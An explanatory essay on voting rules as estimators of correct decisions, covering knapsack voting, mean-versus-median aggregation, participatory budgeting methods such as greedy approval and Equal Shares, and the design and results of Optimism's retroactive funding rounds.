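Each extra dollar of agreement makes a ballot e (about 2.7) times as probable. The true set that would make the ballots most probable is therefore the one with the greatest total agreement, which consists of the dollars with the most votes. As with the Laplace distribution, adding up distances without squaring them leads to a median-like rule. The model is artificial because it allows ballots that fund a project's fourth dollar but not its first. It also assumes independent errors, so it would not correct the committee's shared underestimate of the advice centre.

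The same paper proves that knapsack voting is strategyproof for voters who judge a result by its total distance from their ideal. Pairs of voters can still gain by colluding. Suppose two voters each give the whole $2 budget to project A, a third gives $1 each to B and C, and a fourth gives $1 each to D and E. If all are honest, A gets both dollars. If the third and fourth voters each give $1 to B and $1 to D, those projects tie with A. If the tie is then broken in favour of B and D, each of these voters gets one dollar of what they wanted.

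Total distance may also be a poor measure of what voters care about, because it treats a dollar too few for insulation as just as bad as a dollar too few for debt advice. Goel and colleagues prove only a weaker guarantee when projects differ in value to a voter and each extra dollar for a project is worth no more than the last. Such a voter always has a best ballot that includes every dollar that is likely to win without their help and that they value at least as much as some other dollar on the ballot.

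Boston used knapsack voting as the official method in a 2016 youth vote. In earlier votes in Boston and Cambridge, Goel and colleagues asked some participants which of two projects would bring the community more benefit per dollar. They scored each voting method by the share of comparisons that agreed with its result minus the share that disagreed. Knapsack voting scored 0.26 in Boston and 0.40 in Cambridge. The usual method, in which voters approve a fixed number of projects, scored 0.20 and 0.30. The Boston difference is only slightly larger than the standard errors. The scores measure agreement with residents' opinions, and Goel and colleagues don't claim that knapsack voting produced more benefit for society.

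### When voters would learn from each other

The defence of knapsack voting as an estimator treats a ballot as evidence about a correct split, whereas the proof of strategyproofness treats it as the voter's fixed ideal, which would stay the same if the voter saw everyone else's ballot. Someone who wants the correct split has no fixed ideal, because other members' evidence would change their mind. *Voting with interdependent values* (Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues, 2023) accordingly notes that choosing the median is strategyproof "under a private values assumption".

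Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each audit a third of the advice centre's clients. The correct grant is the average of their three findings, which are independent and each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $60,000. If Ana finds $45,000, she expects Ben's and Carla's findings to average $30,000, so her best estimate of the correct grant is ($45,000 + $30,000 + $30,000)/3, or $35,000.

Honest estimates would waste much of this evidence. If the three members find $45,000, $50,000 and $55,000, the correct grant is $50,000. But each member doesn't know the other two findings and assumes they are average, so the members' estimates are only $35,000, $36,700 and $38,300. Both the mean and the median of these estimates are $36,700.

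Ana also has a reason not to report her estimate honestly when the committee takes the median. Her proposal determines the grant only if it is the middle one. If the other two report honestly, this means that one found less than $45,000 (on average $22,500) and the other found more (on average $52,500). She would then expect the correct grant to be ($45,000 + $22,500 + $52,500)/3 = $40,000, so she should propose more than her honest estimate of $35,000. The same reasoning applies to any higher proposal, until she reaches the top of the range that the others could report. Anyone who finds more than $30,000 will want to exaggerate upwards, and anyone who finds less, downwards.

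Asking members for findings instead of ideal grants, and taking the mean, would solve the problem. If everyone reports honestly, the mean is exactly the correct grant, so members who want that grant have no reason to lie. But if Elsa wanted more money for insulation whatever the auditors found, she could raise the grant by exaggerating. The mean works here because members share an aim. When each member has a fixed ideal instead, the median protects against lying.

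Real committees usually fall between these extremes. Grüner and Kiel, in *Collective Decisions with Interdependent Valuations*, compare the mean and the median when each person's information mainly concerns their own ideal but also bears on everyone else's. Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, studies committees whose organisers can limit which reports members may submit. If information is uniformly distributed and the organisers choose these limits optimally, the mean report produces greater total benefit than the median for a group of any size, however much members' interests depend on one another's information. Such limits would let the town use the mean while restricting exaggeration, but to choose them well it would need to know how its voters' information and interests are related.

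## Choosing projects that cost different amounts

Budget ballots suit projects that can use any amount of money. But a project such as a footbridge is useless if only half built, so most participatory budgeting programmes attach a cost to each project and ask residents which ones the city should fund in full.

Participatory budgeting began in the late 1980s in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where the Workers' Party involved residents in setting priorities for the city budget, from sewage to childcare. *Participatory Budgeting in Europe* (McDonough, 2026) describes a more modest European version. Residents submit ideas, officials check which are eligible, the public votes, and the city carries out the winning projects. Warsaw allocates €30 million a year this way. *Watchdog highlights success of participatory budgets in Poland* (Public Finance Focus, 2019) reports that Polish cities usually open between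 0.5 and 2 percent of their budgets to such votes.

### Three ways to count approvals

Suppose 1,000 residents have $100,000 to spend and each marks the projects they approve of. The 600 homeowners all approve the insulation scheme, the repair workshop and a tool library. The 400 tenants all approve the advice centre, and 50 of them also approve the insulation scheme.

| Project | Cost | Approvals | Approvals per $1,000 |
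|---|---|---|---|
| Insulation scheme | $70,000 | 650 | 9.3 |
| Repair workshop | $30,000 | 600 | 20 |
| Tool library | $40,000 | 600 | 15 |
| Advice centre | $40,000 | 400 | 10 |

Greedy approval, probably the most common rule in practice, goes down the list from most approvals to fewest and funds every project that still fits in the budget. Here it funds the insulation scheme and the workshop. Approval per cost does the same but ranks projects by approvals divided by cost, so it funds the workshop and the tool library.

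The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget, here $100, to spend on projects they approve of. At each step it funds the project with the lowest cost per approver, and the approvers split the bill as equally as their remaining money allows. The workshop is funded first and costs each homeowner $50. The homeowners together have $30,000 left, too little for the tool library. The tenants have just enough to fund the advice centre, at $100 each. A second rule, such as greedy approval, can be used to allocate any money left over, but here it is too little for either remaining project.

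### Why common rules fail the likelihood test

Rey and Endriss (2023), in *Epistemic Selection of Costly Alternatives*, ask whether rules like these can be maximum likelihood estimators of the best set of projects. They argue that a best set can exist even if nobody can identify it at the time of the vote. In their examples from a 2019 vote in Toulouse, it becomes clear only later whether residents will use new compost bins or whether a speed camera will reduce accidents.

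They applied Conitzer and Sandholm's test, which compares the results of counting groups of ballots separately and together. Greedy approval fails this test. Suppose two districts vote on the same three projects, with $40,000 to spend.

| Project | Cost | Approvals in the north | Approvals in the south | All approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compost bins | $20,000 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Speed camera | $20,000 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
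| Playground | $30,000 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

On the northern ballots, greedy approval funds the compost bins first. The remaining budget can't cover the playground, so it goes to the speed camera, which has a single supporter. On the southern ballots, greedy approval funds the speed camera first and then the compost bins. But on the combined ballots it funds the playground first, which leaves too little money for any other project.

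Equal Shares fails even when all projects cost the same. Suppose two projects cost $10,000 each and the budget is $20,000. Both projects get funded if there are two voters who each approve a different project, or two voters who both approve both. When all four vote together, each has $5,000 and each project has three approvers. The approvers of one project pay $3,333 each for it, which leaves the other project's approvers with only $8,333, too little to fund it. Greedy approval could then fund the second project from the unspent money, so this example doesn't rule out Equal Shares with a completion step.

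A third rule, Sequential Phragmén, also fails when all projects cost the same. It gives voters virtual money at a steady rate, and a project wins as soon as its approvers have saved enough to pay for it.

These three rules fail whatever we assume about voters' accuracy, as long as voters err independently and all follow the same pattern of error. Rey and Endriss acknowledge that assuming a shared pattern is a simplification, since people may judge projects in their own district better than projects elsewhere.

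### What survives for rules that maximise welfare

Rey and Endriss then studied rules that score every affordable set of projects and choose the set with the highest score. The simplest score is the total number of approvals for the projects in the set. The rule that uses this score is a maximum likelihood estimator if all projects cost the same and the best set uses the whole budget. In the model that justifies it, the probability of a ballot is proportional to 2 raised to the number of deserving projects it approves. When costs are equal, greedy approval gives the same results as this rule, so the same justification applies to it.

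The justification fails if the best set might leave money unspent. Suppose the town can afford both the workshop and one other project, and compare two possible truths: only the workshop deserves funding, or both projects do. A ballot that is empty or approves only the workshop gives the same score to funding the workshop alone and funding both. If the rule were a maximum likelihood estimator, each of these ballots would have to be equally probable under both truths. A ballot that approves only the other project, or both, gives a higher score to funding both, so it would have to be more probable if both deserve funding. The probabilities of the four possible ballots would then add up to more if both projects deserve funding than if only the workshop does, which is impossible because both sums must equal 1.

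One rule calculates the share of spending that goes to projects each voter approved, multiplies these shares across voters, and chooses the set of projects with the highest product. Whatever the projects cost, this rule is the maximum likelihood estimator if the probability of a ballot is proportional to the share of spending on deserving projects that goes to projects the ballot approves. But this model assumes that every voter approves at least one deserving project. The rule can also leave most of the budget unspent. If two voters both approve one cheap project and disagree about everything else, it funds only the cheap project.

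### Hidden quality and equal costs

Rey and Endriss suggest that the likelihood test may be too demanding. *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (Han and colleagues, January 2026) instead describes how voters form impressions and measures how much value each rule obtains.

Each project in their model has a hidden quality, a whole number from zero upwards that represents how well it will turn out. Each voter independently gets a favourable or unfavourable impression of each project. Han and colleagues assume that a better project is always more likely to make a favourable impression than a worse one, which they call quality dominance. Voters who vote informatively approve exactly the projects that impressed them. The value of a set is the sum of its projects' qualities or, in a second version, the sum of each project's quality times its cost. To measure a rule's performance, they divide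 the expected value of the set it funds by the value of the best affordable set, and take the lowest ratio across all combinations of qualities.

If all projects cost the same, performance approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. This holds for greedy approval, Sequential Phragmén and Equal Shares with a completion step, among others. As in Condorcet's theorem, chance errors average out in a large electorate, so better projects end up with more approvals. With n voters and m projects, the chance that greedy approval misses the best set is at most

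m² × exp(−nD²/2),

where D is the smallest gap in the probability of a favourable impression between a project that belongs in the best set and one that doesn't. With 20 projects and a gap of ten percentage points, 1,800 voters are enough to keep this chance below 5 percent.

Publicity could easily violate quality dominance, which Han and colleagues consider a mild assumption. If a poor project with a good campaign impresses 60 percent of residents and a little-known excellent project impresses 40 percent, a larger electorate is more likely to choose the poor one. The model also assumes that voters' impressions are independent once the qualities are fixed, which excludes shared evidence.

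### Two truths that produce the same votes

When there is no limit on how much project costs can differ, no rule can guarantee more than half of the best possible value. The proof uses two situations that produce the same votes but have different best choices.

Suppose the town has $100,000. The insulation scheme would cost all of it, and 19 small projects would cost $5,000 each. Every project is either good, with a value of 1, or bad, with a value of 0. Residents' impressions might be generous or critical, and the organisers don't know which.

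| | Generous residents | Critical residents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approving the scheme if it is good | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of approving the scheme if it is bad | 40% | 30% |
| Chance of approving a small project if it is good | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of approving a small project if it is bad | 40% | 20% |
| The truth | Only the scheme is good | All 20 projects are good |
| Expected approvals for the scheme | 60% | 60% |
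| Expected approvals for each small project | 40% | 40% |
| Best choice | The scheme (value 1) | The small projects (value 19) |

Any rule that uses only the ballots, the costs and the budget must work the same way in both situations. In a large town, greedy approval funds the insulation scheme, while approval per cost funds the small projects. If residents are generous, the insulation scheme is the right choice and funding the small projects is worthless. If residents are critical, the small projects are the right choice and the insulation scheme yields only a nineteenth of the possible value.

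A rule could fund the scheme with some probability q. Its expected share of the best value would then be q with generous residents and 1 − 18q/19 with critical ones. The two are equal when q is 19/37, so no rule can guarantee more than about 51 percent of the best value. This limit falls towards one half as the number of small projects grows, provided the scheme always costs slightly more than all of them together.

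This is difficult because approvals show which projects are better but not by how much. If projects cost the same, the town needs only their order. To choose between one large project and 19 small ones, it must also know whether the small ones are nearly as good as the large one or worthless.

Voters' predictions of how others will vote could, in principle, supply the missing information. Generous residents would predict that between 40 and 60 percent of voters will approve each small project, so an actual figure of 40 percent would be surprisingly low. Critical residents would predict between 20 and 40 percent, so the same figure would be surprisingly high. The theorem covers only rules that use approval ballots alone, so it doesn't exclude a rule that also uses predictions.

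### How much the range of costs matters

The limit is less severe when costs are closer together. Let α be the highest cost divided by the lowest, and let k be α rounded up to a whole number. If a project's value doesn't depend on its cost and k is at least 3, no rule can guarantee more than (k − 1)/(2k − 3) of the best value. If value is proportional to cost, the limit is α/(2α − 1). In a large electorate, greedy approval achieves at least 1/k of the best value.

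| Highest cost ÷ lowest cost | Guaranteed by greedy approval | Limit for any rule, value independent of cost | Limit for any rule, value proportional to cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 57% | 56% |
| 10 | 10% | 53% | 53% |
| 20 | 5% | 51% | 51% |

When value doesn't depend on cost, the guarantee for greedy approval follows from counting projects. If neither of two affordable sets leaves enough money for another project, one can contain at most k times as many projects as the other. Greedy approval takes the best projects first, so each project it funds can be matched with up to k projects in the best set that are no better than it. The guarantee is weak, but it can't be much stronger, because in the insulation example costs differ by a factor of 20 and greedy approval gets 1/19 of the best value.

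Han and colleagues also simulated the rules with eight projects of quality 0, 1 or 2 and up to 100 voters, averaging the results over 10,000 instances for each setting. With equal costs and a budget for four projects, most rules were close to perfect with only 20 voters. Equal Shares without a completion step did worse because it left money unspent. Greedy Cover, which at each step funds the project with the most approvals from voters who have not yet had a project funded, needed at least 3,000 voters to reach 99 percent.

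When costs differed by up to a factor of five, every rule fell short of the best value but did much better than the worst-case limit of 57 percent. Equal Shares completed by greedy approval did best. Approval per cost came in the next group, ahead of greedy approval alone. This is surprising because the designers of Equal Shares wanted to treat groups of voters fairly, not to find the best projects. The ranking was statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but this doesn't show that the differences matter in practice. The simulated voters satisfied quality dominance and voted informatively.

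### Why honest approval is rarely an equilibrium

Voters who want the best projects may still have reason to vote against their impressions. Suppose the advice centre and the workshop cost the same, and the town can fund only one of them and uses greedy approval. The centre impresses 90 percent of residents if it is good and 50 percent if it is bad, while the workshop impresses 60 percent if it is good and 40 percent if it is bad. Under informative voting, a resident impressed by neither project would approve neither.

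By the pivotal-voter argument, this resident should consider what a tie would imply. With 20 other voters, a tie is over 600 times as likely if only the workshop is good as it is if only the centre is good. If these two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the resident should approve the workshop.

Han and colleagues prove that, in a large electorate, informative voting can be an equilibrium in this two-project case only if

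√(a₁b₀) + √((1 − a₁)(1 − b₀)) = √(a₀b₁) + √((1 − a₀)(1 − b₁)).

Here a₁ and a₀ are the chances that the centre makes a favourable impression if it is good and if it is bad, and b₁ and b₀ are the corresponding chances for the workshop. Each side measures how slowly the probability of a tie shrinks in one of the two situations as the electorate grows. If one side is larger, a tie eventually becomes overwhelming evidence for one of the projects, and some voters will want to ignore their own impressions.

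The equation holds if both projects impress people at the same rates, or if impressions of each project are equally accurate whether it is good or bad. But the cases that satisfy it have measure zero, so four probabilities drawn at random would have no chance of meeting it exactly. A similar condition applies to longer lists of equal-cost projects. It held in seven of 1,000 random cases with five projects and two winners, and in two of 1,000 with six projects and three winners.

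Strategic voters could still choose well despite this result. When costs are equal and the electorate is large, informative voting almost always finds the best set. Because all voters in the model share an aim, McLennan's result implies that some equilibrium does at least as well on average. Voters might not find that equilibrium, but they would lose little by voting informatively, because ties become extremely rare as the electorate grows. Han and colleagues leave strategic voting with unequal costs to future work.

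Their results also depend on a shared standard of value, under which a good project is equally good for everyone. *Participatory Budgeting with Donations*, by Lazos, Markakis and Papasotiropoulos, instead models voters who care only about how well the funded projects match their personal ratings, and who can add their own money to the public budget. The model was partly motivated by Project Catalyst, a cryptocurrency programme that has spent over $79 million on more than 1,600 projects. If the homeowners and tenants in the earlier example vote on personal preference, their approvals show what each group wants, and there may be no single best set of projects. Han and colleagues suggest extending their model to voters who would value the same project differently even if they knew its quality.

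### What happened to funded projects

There is more evidence from real programmes about whether cities completed the winning projects than about how much good the projects did. In communities covered by a report from OIDP, an international network for participatory democracy, the average completion rate was 89.5 percent in the first cycle. A high completion rate matters for Han and colleagues' model, in which quality represents whether a project can work as planned. But it doesn't measure how useful the projects were, since a city can complete a playground that nobody uses.

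*Contribution of Participatory Budgeting to provision and management of basic services* examined more than 20,000 projects worth over $2 billion in 20 cities and found that they were cheaper and better maintained. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found successful projects ranging from sports facilities to public defibrillators, though Public Finance Focus reports that turnout was generally low. These findings suggest that participatory budgeting can deliver useful projects, but they don't show that voters chose better projects than they rejected, because residents' involvement might improve any project they helped to plan.

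*Lisbon Participatory Budgeting Success* (Silva, 2023), a master's thesis, compared winning projects with complaints residents had made at council meetings. The results were positive in 54 percent of the city's parishes. This is weak evidence, because there were few complaints and the people who made them may not have been typical residents. A match also shows only that a project addressed a topic people had complained about, not that it solved the problem.

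Better evidence is scarce partly because cities and researchers have no agreed way to measure success. Sinervo, Pulkkinen and colleagues (2023), in the Finnish study *Onnistunut osallistuva budjetointi*, conclude that participatory budgeting has spread faster than methods for assessing it. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) notes that there is no standard for evaluating impact and instead studies the impact people expect projects to have. Basic monitoring can also be inconsistent. In New York, Gotham Gazette reported that individual council members were responsible for checking that agencies spent the money properly, and that a member who published regular updates on every project was an exception.

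A city could test its voters' judgment more directly by auditing funded projects a year after completion to see whether those with more approvals had done more good for their cost. But it would learn little about the projects that lost, since most would never have been built.

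## A funding programme built on the idea: Optimism's retroactive rounds

Optimism, a blockchain community, held votes on work already completed, whereas some cities vote on proposals. It runs a network built on Ethereum, a larger blockchain. From 2021 it asked selected voters, called badgeholders, to divide a pool of money between projects that had helped the two networks. Each badgeholder had the same voting power, and from the second round the grants were paid in OP, Optimism's digital currency.

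The programme's premise is that "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful". Open Source Observer's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* attributes this sentence to the first description of the mechanism by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. The idea appeared on Optimism's blog on 20 July 2021. Investors back start-ups because they may later sell their shares at a profit, which they call an exit. Wang's *Retroactive public goods funding* (2021) asked what would happen if projects that serve the public also had exits, with payments that depended on how much good they had done. Matuschak's notes, also titled *Retroactive public goods funding*, mention a claim that Lewis Carroll had the same idea in 1894.

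The premise is about agreement, which doesn't guarantee accuracy. Voters who judge projects after the fact don't have to predict whether they will work. But they may still agree on a project only because they have all heard of it, or disagree because they weigh the same facts differently.

### From square roots to a mean

The table summarises the first five rounds.

| Round | Vote | Voters | Projects funded | Total | How votes became grants |
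|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2021 | 22 | 58 | $1 million | Sum of square roots |
| 2 | March 2023 | 69 | 195 | 10 million OP | Mean |
| 3 | November–December 2023 | 145 | 501 | About 30 million OP | Median with a quorum |
| 4 | June–July 2024 | 108 | 230 | 10 million OP | Weights on metrics, with a cap |
| 5 | October 2024 | 111 | 79 | 8 million OP | Median within categories |

Round 1 used a form of quadratic voting. For each project, it added up the square roots of each voter's votes, then divided the money in proportion to these sums. This makes the grants more equal than the votes. Suppose every voter wanted to split the money 90–10 between two projects and divided their votes that way. The square roots would be in a ratio of three to one, so the first project would get only 75 percent of the money. To get the split they wanted, voters would have to divide their votes 81 to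 1.

Buterin's *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021) compared the results with technology grants from Gitcoin, where the public donates to projects and a central fund adds to the donations. Optimism's top project received exactly three times as much as the project in 25th place. On Gitcoin the gap was more than fivefold, and more than 15-fold within each of two technology categories. Buterin attributed the difference to the formula. Gitcoin adds up the square roots of the donations to each project and then squares the total, but Optimism left out the squaring. Squaring would have turned Optimism's threefold gap into a ninefold one.

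Buterin also thought that Optimism's winners were of somewhat higher quality, though he called this highly subjective. Even if he was right, the comparison doesn't confirm the premise, because Optimism's voters were 22 selected people, while anyone could donate through Gitcoin. Buterin acknowledged that either the voters' skill or the advantage of looking back could explain the difference. Separating the two would require the same kind of voters to judge the same projects before and after the work was done.

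Optimism dropped the square roots in Round 2 and used the mean, which leaves a unanimous 90–10 split unchanged. According to Optimism's *RetroPGF2* (2023), the results still differed little between projects with extremely high impact and those with moderate impact. All 195 projects received money. Each of the 69 voters controlled about 145,000 of the 10 million OP, so a single voter could secure about 1,450 OP for a project by giving it 1 percent of their votes.

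Many recipients were surprised by their awards. Optimism took this as a sign that the incentive it hoped for had not yet formed, since a reward can't motivate people who don't expect it.

Voters also lacked a shared standard. Optimism's slogan was "impact = profit", meaning that people should earn as much as the value they had provided to the community, but voters had few explicit criteria for measuring either. One participant reported that people "were not in sync on the criteria". A similar dispute had arisen in Round 1 over whether projects with other sources of money should get less. Buterin thought it made sense to give projects without a business model a little priority, but that voters should mainly consider a project's effect on the world.

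### A median with a quorum

Averages also penalise good projects that few voters know. Buterin gave the example of ethereum.cn, which publishes technical material in Chinese. Almost none of the Round 1 badgeholders could judge how useful it was to Chinese readers, and leaving a project blank counted the same as voting to give it nothing.

In Round 3, Optimism addressed this by taking the median of the votes each project received, ignoring blanks. It required at least 17 votes per project so that a few friends of a project could not set its grant. One badgeholder, quoted in Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* (2024), welcomed the median because it made collusion harder and stopped penalising projects that appeared on few ballots.

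The quorum created its own problems, since a vote meant as criticism could secure a grant. Suppose 16 voters each assign a project 50,000 OP. The project falls one vote short of the quorum and gets nothing. If a seventeenth voter who thinks the project is almost worthless assigns it 1 OP, it qualifies with a median of 50,000 OP.

Applicants who feared missing the quorum lobbied voters. In a small poll that Optimism considered unrepresentative, badgeholders each reported receiving more than 15 direct messages from applicants, and several complained of a popularity contest. Some voters reviewed only projects they already knew and liked, and left the others blank.

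The work was too much for many voters. The median badgeholder spent 16 hours on the round, or about a minute and a half for each of the 643 eligible applications. Optimism concluded that many voters preferred rough judgments of many projects to accurate judgments of a few.

The results favoured small applicants. Protocol Guild, which shares its money between more than 100 full-time contributors, received the largest grant, about 660,000 OP. That came to roughly 6,000 OP per person, while 112 individual applicants received about 15,000 OP each. Some of those individuals may have contributed more than the average Guild member, so the gap doesn't prove that they got too much. But voters judged applications, and the size of an application depends partly on how people choose to group their work.

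### Voting on metrics

In Round 4, Optimism asked badgeholders to weight 16 metrics instead of assigning money to projects, as they had before. The round was limited to applications running on Optimism's own and related networks, and the metrics included the fees an application generated and the number of new users it attracted. A formula combined the weights with each project's data. Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* reports that no project could get more than 500,000 OP, and that projects qualifying for less than 1,000 OP got nothing.

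This method separates two questions that earlier rounds combined. Voters decide how much each kind of achievement should count, and the data show which projects achieved it. The method also saves time, with badgeholders spending an average of two hours voting. Of those surveyed, 71 percent thought it measured impact more accurately than reviewing individual projects.

But metrics can mislead all voters in the same way. Ten of the 16 metrics relied on the same model to decide which accounts belonged to real people. Some voters thought it excluded too many genuine users, and others thought it admitted too many automated accounts.

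Voters could also misunderstand the metrics. Four were logarithmic versions of others on the list, and Optimism found that voters hadn't clearly understood what these would do. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, for example, a project with 1,000 transactions scores 3 and one with 10,000 scores 4, so ten times the activity raises the score by only a third. Another popular option on the ballot gave a bonus to projects with open-source code, which anyone may reuse, but an audit found problems with 20 of the 94 projects that had qualified for it.

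The top fifth of applicants received about 70 percent of the money, a much more unequal distribution than in earlier rounds. Optimism returned to project-based voting in Round 5 for software that was harder to measure. In 2025, voters chose evaluation algorithms to allocate the money, according to Optimism's *Season 7 Guest Voter Selection Experiment Outcomes*.

### Experts and other voters

In Round 5, Optimism tested whether experts vote differently. It identified experts by their contributions to relevant software and invited outside experts to vote alongside its regular badgeholders. Of the 111 voters, 56 counted as experts. Each voter judged one category of 20 to 30 projects.

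In *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)*, Cervone found that experts distinguished more sharply between projects than non-experts did. Experts were 17 of the 22 voters whose ballots varied most between projects, while non-experts were 21 of the 36 whose ballots varied least. If only experts had voted, go-ethereum, a widely used program for running Ethereum, would have received 146,000 OP more than the 235,000 it was awarded.

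To compare the two groups' decisions, Optimism showed people the regular voters' and invited experts' allocations without saying which was which. Optimism's *Citizenship learnings 2024* reports that 70 percent of 28 respondents thought the experts' allocation was more accurate. But 13 of the 28 were the invited experts, who might have recognised their group's choices or agreed with them because they resembled their own. If all 13 preferred their group's allocation, only about seven of the other 15 respondents did.

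A second comparison gave less support to the idea that people can easily recognise the better allocation. Round 6 rewarded work on Optimism's governance, which the regular badgeholders knew well. The guests were volunteers selected at random by Optimism. In a blind poll, regular badgeholders and Optimism's staff thought the badgeholders' allocation was more accurate, while leading delegates from another part of Optimism's governance preferred the guests'. Without an outside measure of impact, neither poll can show which allocation was more accurate.

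Even with experts, Round 5 produced the flattest distribution so far. The largest grant was about 15 times the median grant in Round 3, 38 times in Round 4 and only 2.5 times in Round 5. Some variation was expected because different projects took part in each round. But Cervone attributes the Round 5 result mainly to how people voted, since 80 percent of voters gave money to every project in their category.

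Flat grants reward applicants for dividing up their work. In a comment on Open Source Observer's forum post, Cervone estimated from his memory of typical votes that a small project might get a median of 1 to 2 percent and a large one 3 to 5 percent. A large project that applied as five small ones could then get 5 to 10 percent. Upnode received 62,000 OP for one application in Round 3 and 285,000 OP for three in Round 5. It may also have done more work in the meantime, so the increase doesn't show how much it gained by splitting.

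### Voters with a stake

People who know enough to judge a specialised project often work in the same field. Optimism told badgeholders not to vote for organisations that would pass money to them or their close associates. Buterin believed everyone had followed this rule in Round 1, though voters were unsure what counted as a close connection. In Round 3, Optimism observed a handful of cases of badgeholders using shared recommendation lists to promote their own projects.

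In Round 5, voters declared conflicts of interest in 19 of 2,926 votes on individual projects, or 0.6 percent. This suggests that direct conflicts were rare, although voters may not have reported them all. More than half of the regular and guest voters had received awards from Optimism for past work. These voters could follow the conflict-of-interest rule and still favour the kind of work they do, or support people who might judge their projects in a later round.

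Buterin also warned that public ballots make voters reluctant to oppose a project run by people they know. He favoured trying secret ballots, although these would make it harder for other voters to notice and counteract abuse.

### Simulations of the voting rules

To compare the rules, Briman and colleagues first drew up requirements from Optimism's public discussions and conversations with people involved:

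- Selected voters act responsibly on behalf of the whole community.
- Majority decisions reveal which projects contributed most.
- The community improves the system after each round and spreads power more widely.
- Every voter has equal power, whatever their wealth.
- Rewards match impact.

Briman and colleagues note that these requirements mix common and private values. All voters are supposed to reward impact, but they interpret it differently and may care about their reputations. None of the rules used in the first four rounds was strategyproof. They recommend Majoritarian Phantoms, the moving-phantom rule that minimises the total distance between the result and the ballots.

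They tested its resistance to manipulation on a simplified version of the Round 4 data, in which 108 voters divided 8 million tokens among 229 projects, whereas the real voters had weighted metrics. The tests measured how many tokens someone would have to redirect to raise a project's grant, how many voters they would have to add or remove, how far small random changes moved the result, and how much one voter could change it by putting almost everything on a single project. Majoritarian Phantoms did best overall.

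It came third on alignment with the ground truth, behind the quadratic rule and the mean. Briman and colleagues say its differences from the Round 3 and Round 4 rules on this measure were typically small and not statistically significant.

The alignment test used artificial ballots. The simulation drew a random division of the budget, called the base vote, and treated it as the truth. Each ballot was an equal mixture of the base vote and another random division. If the simulation draws this second division afresh for each voter, a project with a share b of the base vote gets an average share of

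½b + ½(1/m),

where m is the number of projects, because a random division gives each project 1/m on average. Suppose there are five projects and the base vote gives one of them half of the money. The mean ballot approaches 35 percent for that project, halfway between the correct 50 percent and an equal share of 20. More voters bring the result closer to 35 percent, but never to 50. The other rules have similar errors.

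The set-up determines the size of each error. The table shows roughly how much of the budget would go to the wrong projects when there are many voters and hundreds of projects.

| Rule | Share of the budget misallocated |
|---|---|
| Quadratic | 27% |
| Mean | 18% |
| Majoritarian Phantoms | 18% |
| Median, rescaled to fit the budget | 15% |

The median does better than the mean here because the random divisions contain many small shares and a few large ones, and the median removes more of this noise. Majoritarian Phantoms has to raise the medians to use up the budget, which brings its result back to the mean. By this calculation, the quadratic rule should come last, although the paper ranks it first. The simulation may have differed from the published description, or the ranking may contain a mistake.

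Even a correct ranking of the rules would show only how well each one recovers a consensus that the simulation built into every ballot. The test contains no projects with real effects, so it cannot show which rule is better at finding merit. A different assumption about voters' errors could also change the ranking, just as it changes the choice between a mean and a median.

One of the paper's examples of manipulation also fails. It concerns the midpoint rule, which selects the ballot with the smallest total distance from the others. The ballots are (0.9, 0.1), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8), and their total distances are 2.4, 1.4 and 1.8, so the second ballot wins. The paper claims that the first voter can get a better result by reporting (0.5, 0.5), but the totals then become 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0, and the second ballot still wins. With two projects and an odd number of voters, the midpoint rule selects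 the median ballot, so no voter can get a better result by lying.

The paper is still right that the midpoint rule isn't strategyproof, but proving it requires a third project. Suppose the ballots are (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.9, 0.1) and (0, 0.1, 0.9). The second and third ballots tie for the smallest total distance, so the first voter's favourite project gets nothing. If the first voter instead reports (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), that ballot wins and the project gets half the money.

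### How groups could attack the rules

*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) examines what groups of voters or projects could gain by working together. Under the quadratic rule, two voters can gain by trading support. If each puts 100 tokens on a different favourite, each favourite gets √100, or 10 votes. If both split their tokens equally between the two projects, each project gets 2 × √50, or about 14.1 votes.

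Ignoring blanks allows a different attack. Suppose ten voters support a project and five opponents each give it a tiny amount. If the rule takes the mean of the positive votes, the project's score falls by a third, whereas it would not have changed if the opponents had left the project blank. The median can fall further if there is a large gap between the votes near the middle.

Yu and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulated rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects. They calculated a manipulation score by summing the squared changes an attack caused in projects' shares, dividing by the sum of the squared original shares, and multiplying by 100. A score of zero means the attack changed no project's share.

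| Rule | Attack by voters | Attack by projects and their supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.013–0.018 | About 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.4–0.5 | 9,050–9,250 |
| Median | 0.04–0.07 | 9,140–9,300 |

On this evidence they tentatively recommend quadratic voting, with regular changes of voters to make collusion harder. But the scores in the last column come from attacks of unequal strength. When 374 projects start with roughly equal shares, a score above 9,000 means that about half of the budget moved to one project, or a larger share to several. Under the mean, each voter controls less than 1 percent of the budget, so about half of the voters would have to join the attack. In the published formulas, the other votes also stay honest in the quadratic attack but are replaced with a tiny constant in the attacks on the mean and median.

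The quadratic rule limits what colluders can achieve because it gives little weight to concentrated ballots. A voter who spreads 100 tokens evenly over 374 projects adds about 193 votes to the total, while one who gives everything to a single project adds 10. An honest expert who knows that one project did far more good than the rest also loses most of their influence by concentrating their tokens on it.

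### Checking the awards against other evidence

Optimism compared its Round 3 awards with one independent measure, the fees that applications generated for its network. The top 20 percent of projects by fees received only 5 percent of the rewards. Optimism took this as evidence that voters had undervalued projects that brought people to its network. However, fees are an incomplete measure of merit, because a tool that many developers rely on may generate no fees itself. The Round 4 awards can't be checked against fees in the same way, because the formula that set them included fees and other activity.

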